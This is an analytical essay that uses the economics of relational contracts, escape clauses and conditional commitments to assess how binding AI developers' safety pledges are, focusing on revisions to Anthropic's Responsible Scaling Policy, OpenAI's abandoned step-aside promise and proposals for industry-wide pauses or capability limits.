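Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, describes the resulting controls. The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. The corporation must consider only its mission when it makes safety and security decisions, and a committee of the nonprofit can require it to reduce risks. It is unclear whether helping a rival counts as a safety decision. If it does, the directors would have to ignore the cost to shareholders, which they could otherwise take into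 account. Formal control may also give less power than it appears to, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman and took him back within five days.

OpenAI now seems to have dropped the promise. Its April 2026 principles do not mention stepping aside, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer do so. OpenAI did not need any outsider's consent to leave the promise out. Even before then, a rival could hardly have proved that it was ahead, because the comparison depended partly on OpenAI's unpublished research.

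### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic has revised its threshold much more openly. It worries that once AI does much of the work of AI research, progress could outrun the company's ability to manage the risks. It added a threshold for this in October 2024, divided it into two levels in March 2025, and reworded it three times in 2026, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and version 3.4.

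| Version | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost; or Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation |
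| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate seen without such help, and further acceleration must be likely, where 3.1 required only that it could happen |

Version 3.0 set the threshold relative to progress in a past period, which outsiders could estimate for themselves. Version 3.1 set it relative to how fast progress would be without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic described the revision as mostly clarification but acknowledged some substantive changes to the threshold.

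A hypothetical example shows what changed in July. Suppose the fastest progress ever sustained without AI was 10 units a year. Suppose also that research has since become harder, so progress without AI would now be 5 units a year, but AI keeps it at 10. That is double the unaided rate, so it passes the speed test in version 3.1. It fails the test in version 3.4, which also requires double the earlier record, or 20 units a year.

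Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. If other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution, progress may continue at the same pace. That is a sensible reason for the change, but the change, which took effect on 8 July, still made the threshold harder to reach. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold.

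Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and makes the judgment calls about what it means. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can choose directors. Residual control, the right to decide what the policy leaves open, therefore lies within the company's own structure, although not entirely with its managers.

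If Anthropic narrowed the threshold to avoid meeting it, the change did not work for long. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the events through the company's filings for its stock market listing. In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

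The words "observe or expect" made this possible. Measurements of progress arrive after the research that caused it, so a company that waits for them may act too late. But outsiders cannot easily check a company's expectations. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw private data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The announcement is only modest evidence that Anthropic will apply the threshold against its own interests, since investors may welcome news of faster progress.

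When the threshold is met, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally still decide whether development continues, so control does not transfer in the way Aghion and Bolton described. The threshold instead calls for measures such as ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of AI development, which GovAI describes as a commitment to pursue goals in a separate safety roadmap. Anthropic can revise that roadmap, and it had already dropped its earlier pledge to pause, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

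Control does shift in one situation. The board and the trust must both approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other developers' models already pose. This resembles the alarm in the worked example, except that the managers can strongly influence the signal, because they approve the report that makes the argument.

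The November announcement also exposed a new gap in the external review rule. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. But it declared the threshold met because of expected progress, without identifying a current model that had crossed it, so it is unclear whether the announcement alone brings the next report under this rule. The trust can request an external review regardless, a power it has had since April 2026, though the policy allows that review to be private.

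## Relational contracts: when reputation is enough to keep a promise

Businesses often rely on incomplete agreements and never go to court over them. In the early 1960s, the law professor Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 businesspeople and lawyers, most connected with Wisconsin manufacturers. In *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), he found that they often planned their deals loosely and rarely sued. By law, a buyer who cancelled an order owed the seller its lost profit as well as its expenses. But all ten purchasing agents he asked about cancellations expected to pay only the seller's major expenses, and all 17 sales staff said they often had to accept cancellations.

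These firms had other reasons to keep their promises. A salesperson and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years. An unhappy buyer could withhold payment, order from someone else next time and complain to other buyers at trade meetings. Buyers could also test most products, so the two sides could seldom honestly disagree about whether the seller had supplied what it promised.

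People took more care over unusual deals. When the Empire State Building was sold for $65 million, more than 100 lawyers for 34 parties produced a 400-page contract.

Macaulay warned that the choice of firms might have biased the results, but later wrote in *Stone Soup Mini-Course* that many studies of manufacturers and their suppliers had largely supported the article.

A decision to pause at a danger threshold resembles the sale of the skyscraper more than a routine order. It is rare, the stakes are very large, and outsiders can hardly check whether the developer has kept its promise. Yet developers have backed most such promises only with their reputations.

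### When keeping a promise pays

In economics, a relational contract is an understanding that both sides keep because they value their continuing relationship, rather than because a court would enforce it. According to Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2001), its main advantage is that it can depend on facts that both sides see but neither could prove to a judge. For example, a manager can promise a bonus for good work without defining good work. The drawback is that each side keeps its word only while the relationship is worth more to it than what it would gain by breaking its word. The paper's model of bonuses builds on one that Clive Bull published in 1987.

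The same reasoning gives a condition under which a developer will keep a safety pledge. Let G be the developer's gain from breaking the pledge, R the value to it of being trusted in each period, and d the weight it puts on the next period relative to the current one. If a period is a quarter and d is 0.95, the developer values a dollar next quarter at 95 cents today.

1. If the developer breaks the pledge, it gains G now.
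2. People then stop trusting it for good. It loses R next quarter, which is worth dR today, then R in the following quarter, which is worth d²R, and so on.
3. These losses, dR + d²R + d³R + …, add up to [d/(1 − d)] × R.

The developer therefore keeps the pledge if

G ≤ [d/(1 − d)] × R.

As an invented example, suppose trust is worth $0.5 billion a quarter and d is 0.95. Then d/(1 − d) is 19 and future trust is worth $9.5 billion, so the company accepts a delay that costs it $6 billion.

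R measures how much better off the company is with people's trust than without it. In Baker and colleagues' model, a good fallback makes a promise harder to sustain. A developer that could hire, sell and raise money almost as easily without a reputation for safety has a small R, however much people admire it.

Ownership also affects what happens when a promise is broken. An employer who refuses to pay a promised bonus still owns what the employee made, while an independent supplier can hold on to the goods. Similarly, an AI company that breaks a promise to its own safety team keeps the tests the team designed, but an outside laboratory could withhold its tests. In the model, however, an independent supplier may spend effort making the goods attractive to other buyers instead of improving them for this one.

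### How a pledge erodes

Now suppose there is a 20% chance each quarter that reputation stops mattering to the company, perhaps because it has pulled decisively ahead of its rivals or its owners have sold it. The weight on the next quarter falls to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and future trust is worth only about $1.6 billion. The company breaks the pledge to avoid the $6 billion delay. Much smaller changes have the same effect:

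| Change to the example | Expected loss of trust | Cost of the delay | Pledge kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9.5 billion | $6 billion | Yes |
| 20% chance each quarter that reputation stops mattering | $1.6 billion | $6 billion | No |
| 3% chance each quarter that reputation stops mattering | $5.9 billion | $6 billion | No |
| People trust the company again after two years | $3.2 billion | $6 billion | No |
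| Outsiders have an even chance of discovering the breach | $4.8 billion | $6 billion | No |
| A closer race makes delay more expensive | $9.5 billion | $10 billion | No |

The company would keep the pledge in every row if it also stood to forfeit a $5 billion bond when someone discovered a breach.

The last row may be the most familiar outside AI. *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) describes a study of 161 countries that counted 98 nationalisations of foreign-owned oil assets between 1960 and 2006. Governments were more likely to seize the assets when oil prices were high, which raised the gain from breaking their word, and where political institutions were weak, which probably reduced the penalty.

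Gibbons and Henderson also explain why a promise can be worth making even if both sides expect it to fail eventually. The two sides can cooperate until the temptation to break the promise passes a certain level. Google's promise to exclude weapons fits this pattern.

If the temptation to break a promise rises and falls, the two sides may do best by expecting less of each other when it is high. Companies that collude on prices appear to do this, since their profit margins shrink in booms, when undercutting the others is most profitable. For AI developers, this suggests that a modest pledge they would keep in a close race may protect people better than a strict one they would break.

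Outsiders also have to guess how much a developer still needs their trust, because the developer knows far more than they do about how close it is to a decisive lead. Halac's *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) studies an employer that alone knows its alternatives to the relationship. If the employer has the bargaining power, it gains by understating those alternatives to make its promises more believable, and then breaking the promises. A developer that expects to stop needing outsiders' trust soon has a similar reason to appear dependent on it.

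Breaches that are hard to see are a further difficulty. In 2003, Jonathan Levin showed that when performance is a matter of judgement, the best relational contract ends the relationship after a poor result. For a safety pledge, the public would have to withdraw its trust after any serious incident, even one a careful developer could not have prevented. People may be reluctant to do that, especially if they find the company's products useful.

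The formula is more useful for identifying what weakens a pledge than for predicting when it will fail. The standard theory, as Watson describes it in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, assumes a relationship with no fixed end, stable conditions and no private information at the start. None of these assumptions fits AI development well.

### When people understand a promise differently

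A pledge can also fail when everyone means to keep it, because they may understand it differently. Gibbons and Henderson call this the problem of clarity and distinguish it from the problem of credibility, which is whether people believe the promise.

The cord on Toyota's assembly lines illustrates the problem of clarity. A worker who sees a problem pulls the cord to call a supervisor, which may stop the whole line. No manual can list every problem that justifies pulling the cord, so workers and supervisors have to learn from experience which problems do, and what happens to someone who pulls it by mistake. If a supervisor criticises a worker for a false alarm, the worker may conclude that the company never meant its promise to welcome warnings. An AI company that asks its staff to raise concerns before a release faces the same difficulty.

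Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues (2021), in *Building an Equilibrium*, had buyers and sellers trade in fixed pairs over several rounds of a laboratory experiment. The participants knew that conditions would change but not how, and they could write a non-binding agreement before trading. Pairs that wrote a broad principle that could also apply to new conditions earned more after the change than pairs that wrote a narrow rule for the conditions they knew.

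The researchers then prompted more pairs to write principles. More of them settled on the best quality of goods immediately after the change, but some buyers paid less than the sellers expected. The resulting conflicts prevented any lasting improvement. Pairs that find a good principle on their own may simply understand each other better.

Google's reporting promise and xAI's limit on lying had the kind of problem that the experiment suggests narrow rules will have. OpenAI's duty to humanity is broad enough to apply to any situation, but people disagree about what it requires. This disagreement also weakens the penalty for a breach, because staff and customers are unlikely to withdraw their trust together unless most of them agree the company has broken its word.

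### Who can punish a developer?

Most members of the public have little that a developer would miss if they withdrew it. Staff, customers, investors and rivals have more.

Staff probably have the most leverage over a developer, because leading researchers are hard to replace. They do not always use it for safety. In November 2023, for example, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman.

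In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw the posts. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake.

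Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly with Coxon about the danger. Hubinger personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

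These departures differ from the punishment in the formula. To deter a company from breaking a pledge, staff must be likely to leave if it does and stay if it doesn't. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) mentions Anthropic's withdrawn promise to halt development alongside Coxon's resignation, but Coxon's main objection was to the race itself. People who follow Bengio's advice may slow a company down or draw attention to the danger, but once they have left, they can no longer threaten to leave over the next broken promise.

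As an invented example, suppose 40 researchers would resign over a broken pledge, and each departure would cost the company $5 million a quarter. The total loss would be $200 million a quarter, which has a present value of $3.8 billion when d is 0.95. If 20 of them have already left for other reasons, the threatened loss falls to $1.9 billion. Both figures are upper limits, since the company would hire replacements.

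Employees may also consider a breach justified. The Pioneer's *AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes Coxon describing colleagues at Anthropic who understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves". Someone who believes this could think that breaking a promise to pause is the safer choice, and stay at the company.

Resignations may do more good by informing outsiders than by hurting the company. Coxon could describe how people inside two companies thought about the risk, and the posts prompted a frank public answer from a senior colleague. When outsiders know more, they can more easily discover a broken pledge, so the company is more likely to face consequences for breaking it.

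An AI company's customers have less reason to act on a broken pledge than the buyer of a faulty machine in Macaulay's study, who suffered from the fault. Their product may work well even though the company skipped a safety test, and any catastrophe would harm mostly other people. Some customers even punish a developer for keeping its word, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

A company can also replace the customers it loses. Gibbons and Henderson cite a study of Vietnamese firms in the 1990s that found suppliers gave buyers more credit when there were few similar suppliers nearby. A buyer who failed to pay would have struggled to find another supplier. Developers that disappoint cautious customers, by contrast, can usually sell to less cautious ones.

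Investors can pressure managers to keep a pledge, but they also profit from an early release. They are most likely to object if a breach exposes the company to lawsuits or makes them doubt what managers tell them.

Rival developers understand the technology and watch each other closely. But when one breaks a safety pledge, a rival's easiest response is to drop its own precautions, which leaves the public with two careless developers instead of one.

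### A race in which rivals can punish cheating

A rival could instead punish a broken promise by slowing down the developer that made it. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues studied this in a mathematical model of two developers racing for a large prize (*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, 2022).

In each round, a developer works either safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which costs nothing and is faster. Unsafe work risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. The table below shows a developer's average gain per round when unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. A gain of 1 is what the developer would get by working safely and winning the whole prize. The table leaves out the much smaller costs and income of each round.

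| | If the other developer is safe | If the other developer is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Work safely | 0.5 | 0 |
| Work unsafely | 0.75 | 0.375 |

At this speed, the model predicts that developers will drift into unsafe work if the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. In that range, each developer gains more from unsafe work whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both worked safely. If the chance is higher, each developer gains more by working safely, and if it is lower, unsafe work is better for both in the model.

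Han and colleagues then let two developers promise each other to work safely. The promise takes effect only if both make it. If one cheats, the other can slow it down, but also slows itself somewhat. Alternatively, an outside institution can slow the cheater down. A developer that never promised faces no penalty. The researchers calculated which strategies would spread in a population of 100 developers who tend to copy the more successful ones.

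When the risk was low, most developers declined to promise and worked unsafely. In the lower part of the 33–78% range, the most successful strategy was to promise, punish cheats, and work unsafely against anyone who refused to promise. At higher risks, safe work prevailed. Penalising all unsafe work, whether or not the developer had made a promise, could also suppress unsafe work when the risk was low, which Han and colleagues regard as over-regulation. If punishing others greatly reduced the punisher's own payoff, some developers promised and then cheated.

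The penalty in this example is severe, cutting a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe developer. No resignation or lost contract described so far has come close to slowing an AI company that much. In the version with an outside institution, halving the penalty made the promises less effective in the range where developers most needed them.

The model also treats a disaster as a loss only to the developer that caused it, which is why unsafe work can come out ahead even with a 30% chance of disaster. If the model included harm to the public, safe work would be better for society at lower levels of risk, and developers' interests would conflict with the public's over a wider range.

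Other assumptions make promises look easier to enforce than they are. The model assumes that developers can identify a cheat and that each works either safely or unsafely throughout the race. It also assumes that they learn by copying successful developers, which requires many races, but a race for a decisive lead in AI might happen only once. Most of the results hold with more developers, but the range in which the benefits of caution outweigh its drawbacks disappears as their number grows.

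The result therefore supports voluntary promises that carry a penalty for breaking them, and Han and colleagues consider that penalty essential. A developer that breaks an ordinary safety pledge can usually keep developing AI at full speed.

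## Strict pledges, escape clauses and pledges that depend on rivals

A developer can prepare for hard cases by including an escape clause, a term that lets it depart from its pledge under stated conditions. If the clause is too easy to use, the pledge means little. Without one, the developer may have to choose between breaking its promise and keeping one that has become harmful.

The economist Susanne Lohmann worked out how hard it should be to escape a commitment in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). A government that controls interest rates is tempted to allow more inflation than it announced, so in Lohmann's model it appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The banker keeps prices steady in ordinary years but does too little for employment after a severe shock. Lohmann therefore let the government overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. The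 best penalty is large enough to protect the banker's independence in ordinary years but small enough that the government will still overrule the banker in a crisis. This works better than letting the government overrule the banker freely or not at all.

In the model, the government never overrules the banker. After a severe shock, the banker gives way just enough that overruling is no longer worth the penalty it carries. A safety trustee with a veto over releases might do the same if managers could overrule the trustee but faced a penalty for doing so.

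New Zealand's 1989 central bank law had an escape clause of this kind. The government could override the bank's inflation target, but only through a public order that lasted no more than a year.

### What an exit should cost

Suppose a company has pledged not to release any model that crosses a danger threshold, and that releasing one would harm the public by 5 units. In four cases out of five, the company would gain 3 units from a release. In the fifth, the new model also fixes a serious security flaw in the old one, and the company would gain 12. Adding the company's gain to the public's loss, a release makes the world 2 units worse off in the ordinary case and 7 units better off in the urgent one.

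| Rule | Ordinary case | Urgent case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The company decides freely | −2 | +7 | −0.2 |
| The company may release if it bears a cost of 4 | 0 | +3 | 0.6 |
| The company may release if it pays 4 to the public | 0 | +7 | 1.4 |

The third row assumes that the company's loss, such as damage to its reputation, benefits no one, while the fourth assumes that the public receives the full amount the company pays.

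The company uses the clause whenever its gain exceeds the cost, F. To separate the two cases, F must therefore satisfy

3 < F < 12.

If the cost is a pure loss, F must also be below 7. Otherwise, using the clause destroys more than the urgent release is worth. The company must not be able to avoid the cost, for example by redefining the threshold instead of invoking the clause. F must also rise as the company grows, since a cost of 4 will not deter a company that stands to gain 30.

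The example leaves out that an AI model may be valuable for the same reason it is dangerous. If the harm in the urgent case were 40 instead of 5, the company would still pay 4 and release the model, because its own gain is still 12. A price of 40 would prevent that, but somebody would have to estimate the harm first. A good escape clause for AI therefore needs both a price and a condition that someone outside the company can check.

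### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a strict pledge with a narrow escape clause. In the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

The company could amend the policy with its board's approval. It also said that it might loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would first consult governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could. This was close to Lohmann's design, because the escape clause covered only a narrow condition and the consultation and explanation discouraged the company from using it.

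Anthropic first revised the details of its pledge. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that the short deadline had led to rushed testing. It also dropped a requirement that tests leave a safety margin for models trained with six times as much computing power, because it could not predict such margins with confidence.

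In March 2025, Anthropic withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that reached the level below. In May, the month it first activated its ASL-3 security measures, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers those measures had to stop. It explained that it was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect that threat.

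These changes had technical reasons and left the central promise in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But by then the escape clause had become broader. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that it would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the danger and seriously try to persuade the American government to regulate.

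Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the central promise. Anthropic now separates the safety measures it plans to take regardless of what other companies do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It no longer commits to taking the recommended measures on its own. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

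Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. So it gave up the promise before a careless rival had appeared, though it could have waited and used the existing escape clause if one did. Some of the clause's duties survive. If Anthropic relies partly on rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it must describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

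In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which was already true of any company. It now bases its own plans on public goals that it calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. Soft goals can evidently influence a company too, at least where meeting them does not delay a product.

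The latest version of the policy appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

### Three promises that depend on rivals

In an appendix to the new policy, Anthropic makes three promises that apply only if its competitors are in a certain position. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it promises |
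|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | No competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, with delays if necessary |
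| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic itself decides whether any of the three situations applies, normally through its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell and will have to use its best judgement.

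The promises to delay leave out the situation that many people worry about most, a close race with at least one careless competitor. In such a race, Anthropic is not clearly in the lead and its competitors are not all careful, so neither promise binds it, even if four of its five rivals are careful. Uncertainty has the same effect, because both promises require strong or clear evidence.

Even if Anthropic has a clear lead, it must delay only until that lead is gone. If it is four months ahead and needs nine months to show that a model is safe, its duty to delay ends after about four months. Under the promise, the company uses its lead for safety work, which could be valuable, but the promise does not guarantee that the work gets finished.

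The first promise also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the company's November 2026 announcement that it had met its research threshold could trigger it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the promise already applies, because Anthropic did not say when it expects the future models behind that announcement.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

In April 2025, OpenAI added a different kind of escape clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and also to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

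The main difference from Anthropic's appendix is that OpenAI's requirements apply even when little is known about rivals. They stay in place until a rival's release gives OpenAI grounds to loosen them, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay do not start until it has good evidence about its competitors. Outsiders can also see OpenAI's trigger more easily, because a release is public, although they may still disagree about whether the system is high-risk or the safeguards are comparable.

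Public acknowledgement is the only clear deterrent to OpenAI using its escape clause, and it may be a weak one. A company that can blame a reckless competitor will probably lose less trust than one that loosens its safeguards unprompted. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the clause's conditions. The pledge would be stronger if an outside body had to confirm that the rival's system was dangerous.

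### Karnofsky's case and the critics'

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who worked on the policy, defended version 3.0 in a personal capacity. One argument was that the people who assess a model have a strong reason to find that it has not crossed a threshold if declaring that it has would force the company to stop.

Anthropic's record gives this some support. Two weeks before the rewrite, it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but admitted that this had become harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. In November, under the new policy, it declared the revised threshold met. The company may have found it easier to be candid once doing so no longer required it to stop. But the same events also fit a less flattering explanation, that a warning is easy to issue when it doesn't require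 the company to stop. Anthropic could instead have kept the consequence and let someone outside the company decide when a model had crossed the threshold.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one company would achieve much, and says that bringing about a large voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. Whether a lone pause helps depends on how rivals respond. Suppose three developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The total risk is

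1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%.

If one pauses and the others don't change, the risk falls to about 9.8%. If the other two become more careless and their risk rises to 8% each, the total is 15.4%, and the pause has made things worse. The break-even point is about 7.4% each. Anthropic therefore needs evidence that its absence would make other developers much more dangerous. They would plausibly lose a competitor that sets an example, but they would also face less pressure to hurry.

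Events in November 2026 weakened the claim that a company cannot afford to act alone. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also disclosed a training delay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's share price rose on the news.

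One rise in a share price is weak evidence. Investors may have concluded that the unreleased model was impressive, and a short delay costs much less than an indefinite one. In the essay that announced these steps, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which is a new pledge that depends on the company's own beliefs.

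Karnofsky also argues that commitments are hard to get right years in advance. The testing deadlines of 2023 are a minor example. A more serious one is security against the most capable state hackers. According to a report by the research organisation RAND, which Anthropic cites, the highest level of protection is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that promised to reach that level before going further might have to stop indefinitely.

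This is a good reason not to promise particular safeguards for models that do not yet exist, but a weaker reason to drop the general promise to hold a model back until the risk was acceptable, which left the method open. If a company cannot find any method, that may be exactly when the public would want it to stop.

Critics object that Anthropic had encouraged people to see the promise as firm. In October 2023, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger published an essay called *RSPs are pauses done right*. Karnofsky agrees that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was irrevocably binding itself, but points out that it had always kept the right to revise the policy. Both points can be true, because a reader of the full text would have found the escape clauses, while someone who heard the policy summed up as a commitment to pause might not have known of them.

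People also seem to have relied on Anthropic's reputation for caution. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Anthropic thus benefited from its pledges before keeping them required any sacrifice, as in the time-inconsistency example. Whether such reliance gives anyone a legal claim is a separate question.

Anthropic's policy did lead the company to introduce safeguards in cases of doubt, so critics go too far when they say that a promise one may rewrite is not a promise at all. Requiring board approval and a public record of changes put some limit on amendments, but the pledge was still too easy to remove. Anthropic attracted criticism for removing it, including from safety advocates who had once been close allies, but it did not have to get an outsider's consent, forfeit any money or delay a model.

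The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, cautiously sided with Anthropic. It thought being honest about constraints was better than retaining commitments that the company would not follow in practice. It welcomed the new risk reports and safety goals, but noted that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. Its main worry was that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

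The worry is reasonable, but the loosening began before version 3.0. Anthropic's policy already let it lower its safeguards if a rival lacked them, and OpenAI had adopted its adjustment clause ten months earlier. GovAI's case for honesty is also strongest if Anthropic would have broken the old promise. If Anthropic might have kept it, even for a while, replacing it made the policy more honest but also gave up some protection.

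### Pausing only if others pause

A company that fears being the only one to stop can promise to stop if its rivals do. Suppose each of two developers gets 4 if both pause and 2 if neither does. A developer that pauses alone gets 0, and one that carries on alone gets 3. If p is the chance that the other is really pausing, pausing is worthwhile if

4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p),

which means that p must be at least two-thirds. More rivals make this harder to achieve. If each of three rivals is 90% likely to be pausing, and one defector is enough to spoil the pause, the chance that all three are doing so is 73%. With four rivals it is 66%, which is just too low.

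The promise needs more support if carrying on alone pays 6, because each developer then prefers to cheat even when certain that the other has stopped. Suppose that with probability q the other developer discovers the cheating early, resumes work and reduces the cheat's payoff to 2. Pausing is now worthwhile only if

4 ≥ 6(1 − q) + 2q,

so the chance of discovery must be at least one-half.

The weakest part of a pledge that depends on rivals is detecting whether they comply. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause AI development. It did not propose to stop by itself. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic said a credible slowdown would require several leading laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others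 had stopped. Anthropic warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that any developer that continued could take the lead.

Each company would have to know at least whether its rivals were training large models, how capable those models were and what safeguards they had. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The division of computing power would be the most useful measure for checking a pause, since a large training run needs a lot of it. But a company could describe the run as something else, so someone with inside access would have to check the figures.

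Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. If every leading developer did so, the evaluators could confirm a pause without passing on technical secrets. But if only one company does this, it learns nothing about its rivals.

### A shared limit on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a simpler thing to measure. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes the proposal as a set of limits that the whole industry would share, with perplexity as the common measure. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next words probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its loss is

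L = −(1/n)(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ),

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower scores, so a limit on capability is a score that companies promise not to go below. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would adopt the limits individually and cross one only when its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

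On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into company policy. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on the limits. This was a shift in emphasis from June, when OpenAI had stressed that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules.

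Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if companies agree on numbers, because a numerical limit would be much easier to check than a promise to avoid "unacceptable risk". But an evolving limit is only as firm as the procedure for changing it. If each company decides for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient, it holds residual control, as Anthropic does under its policy.

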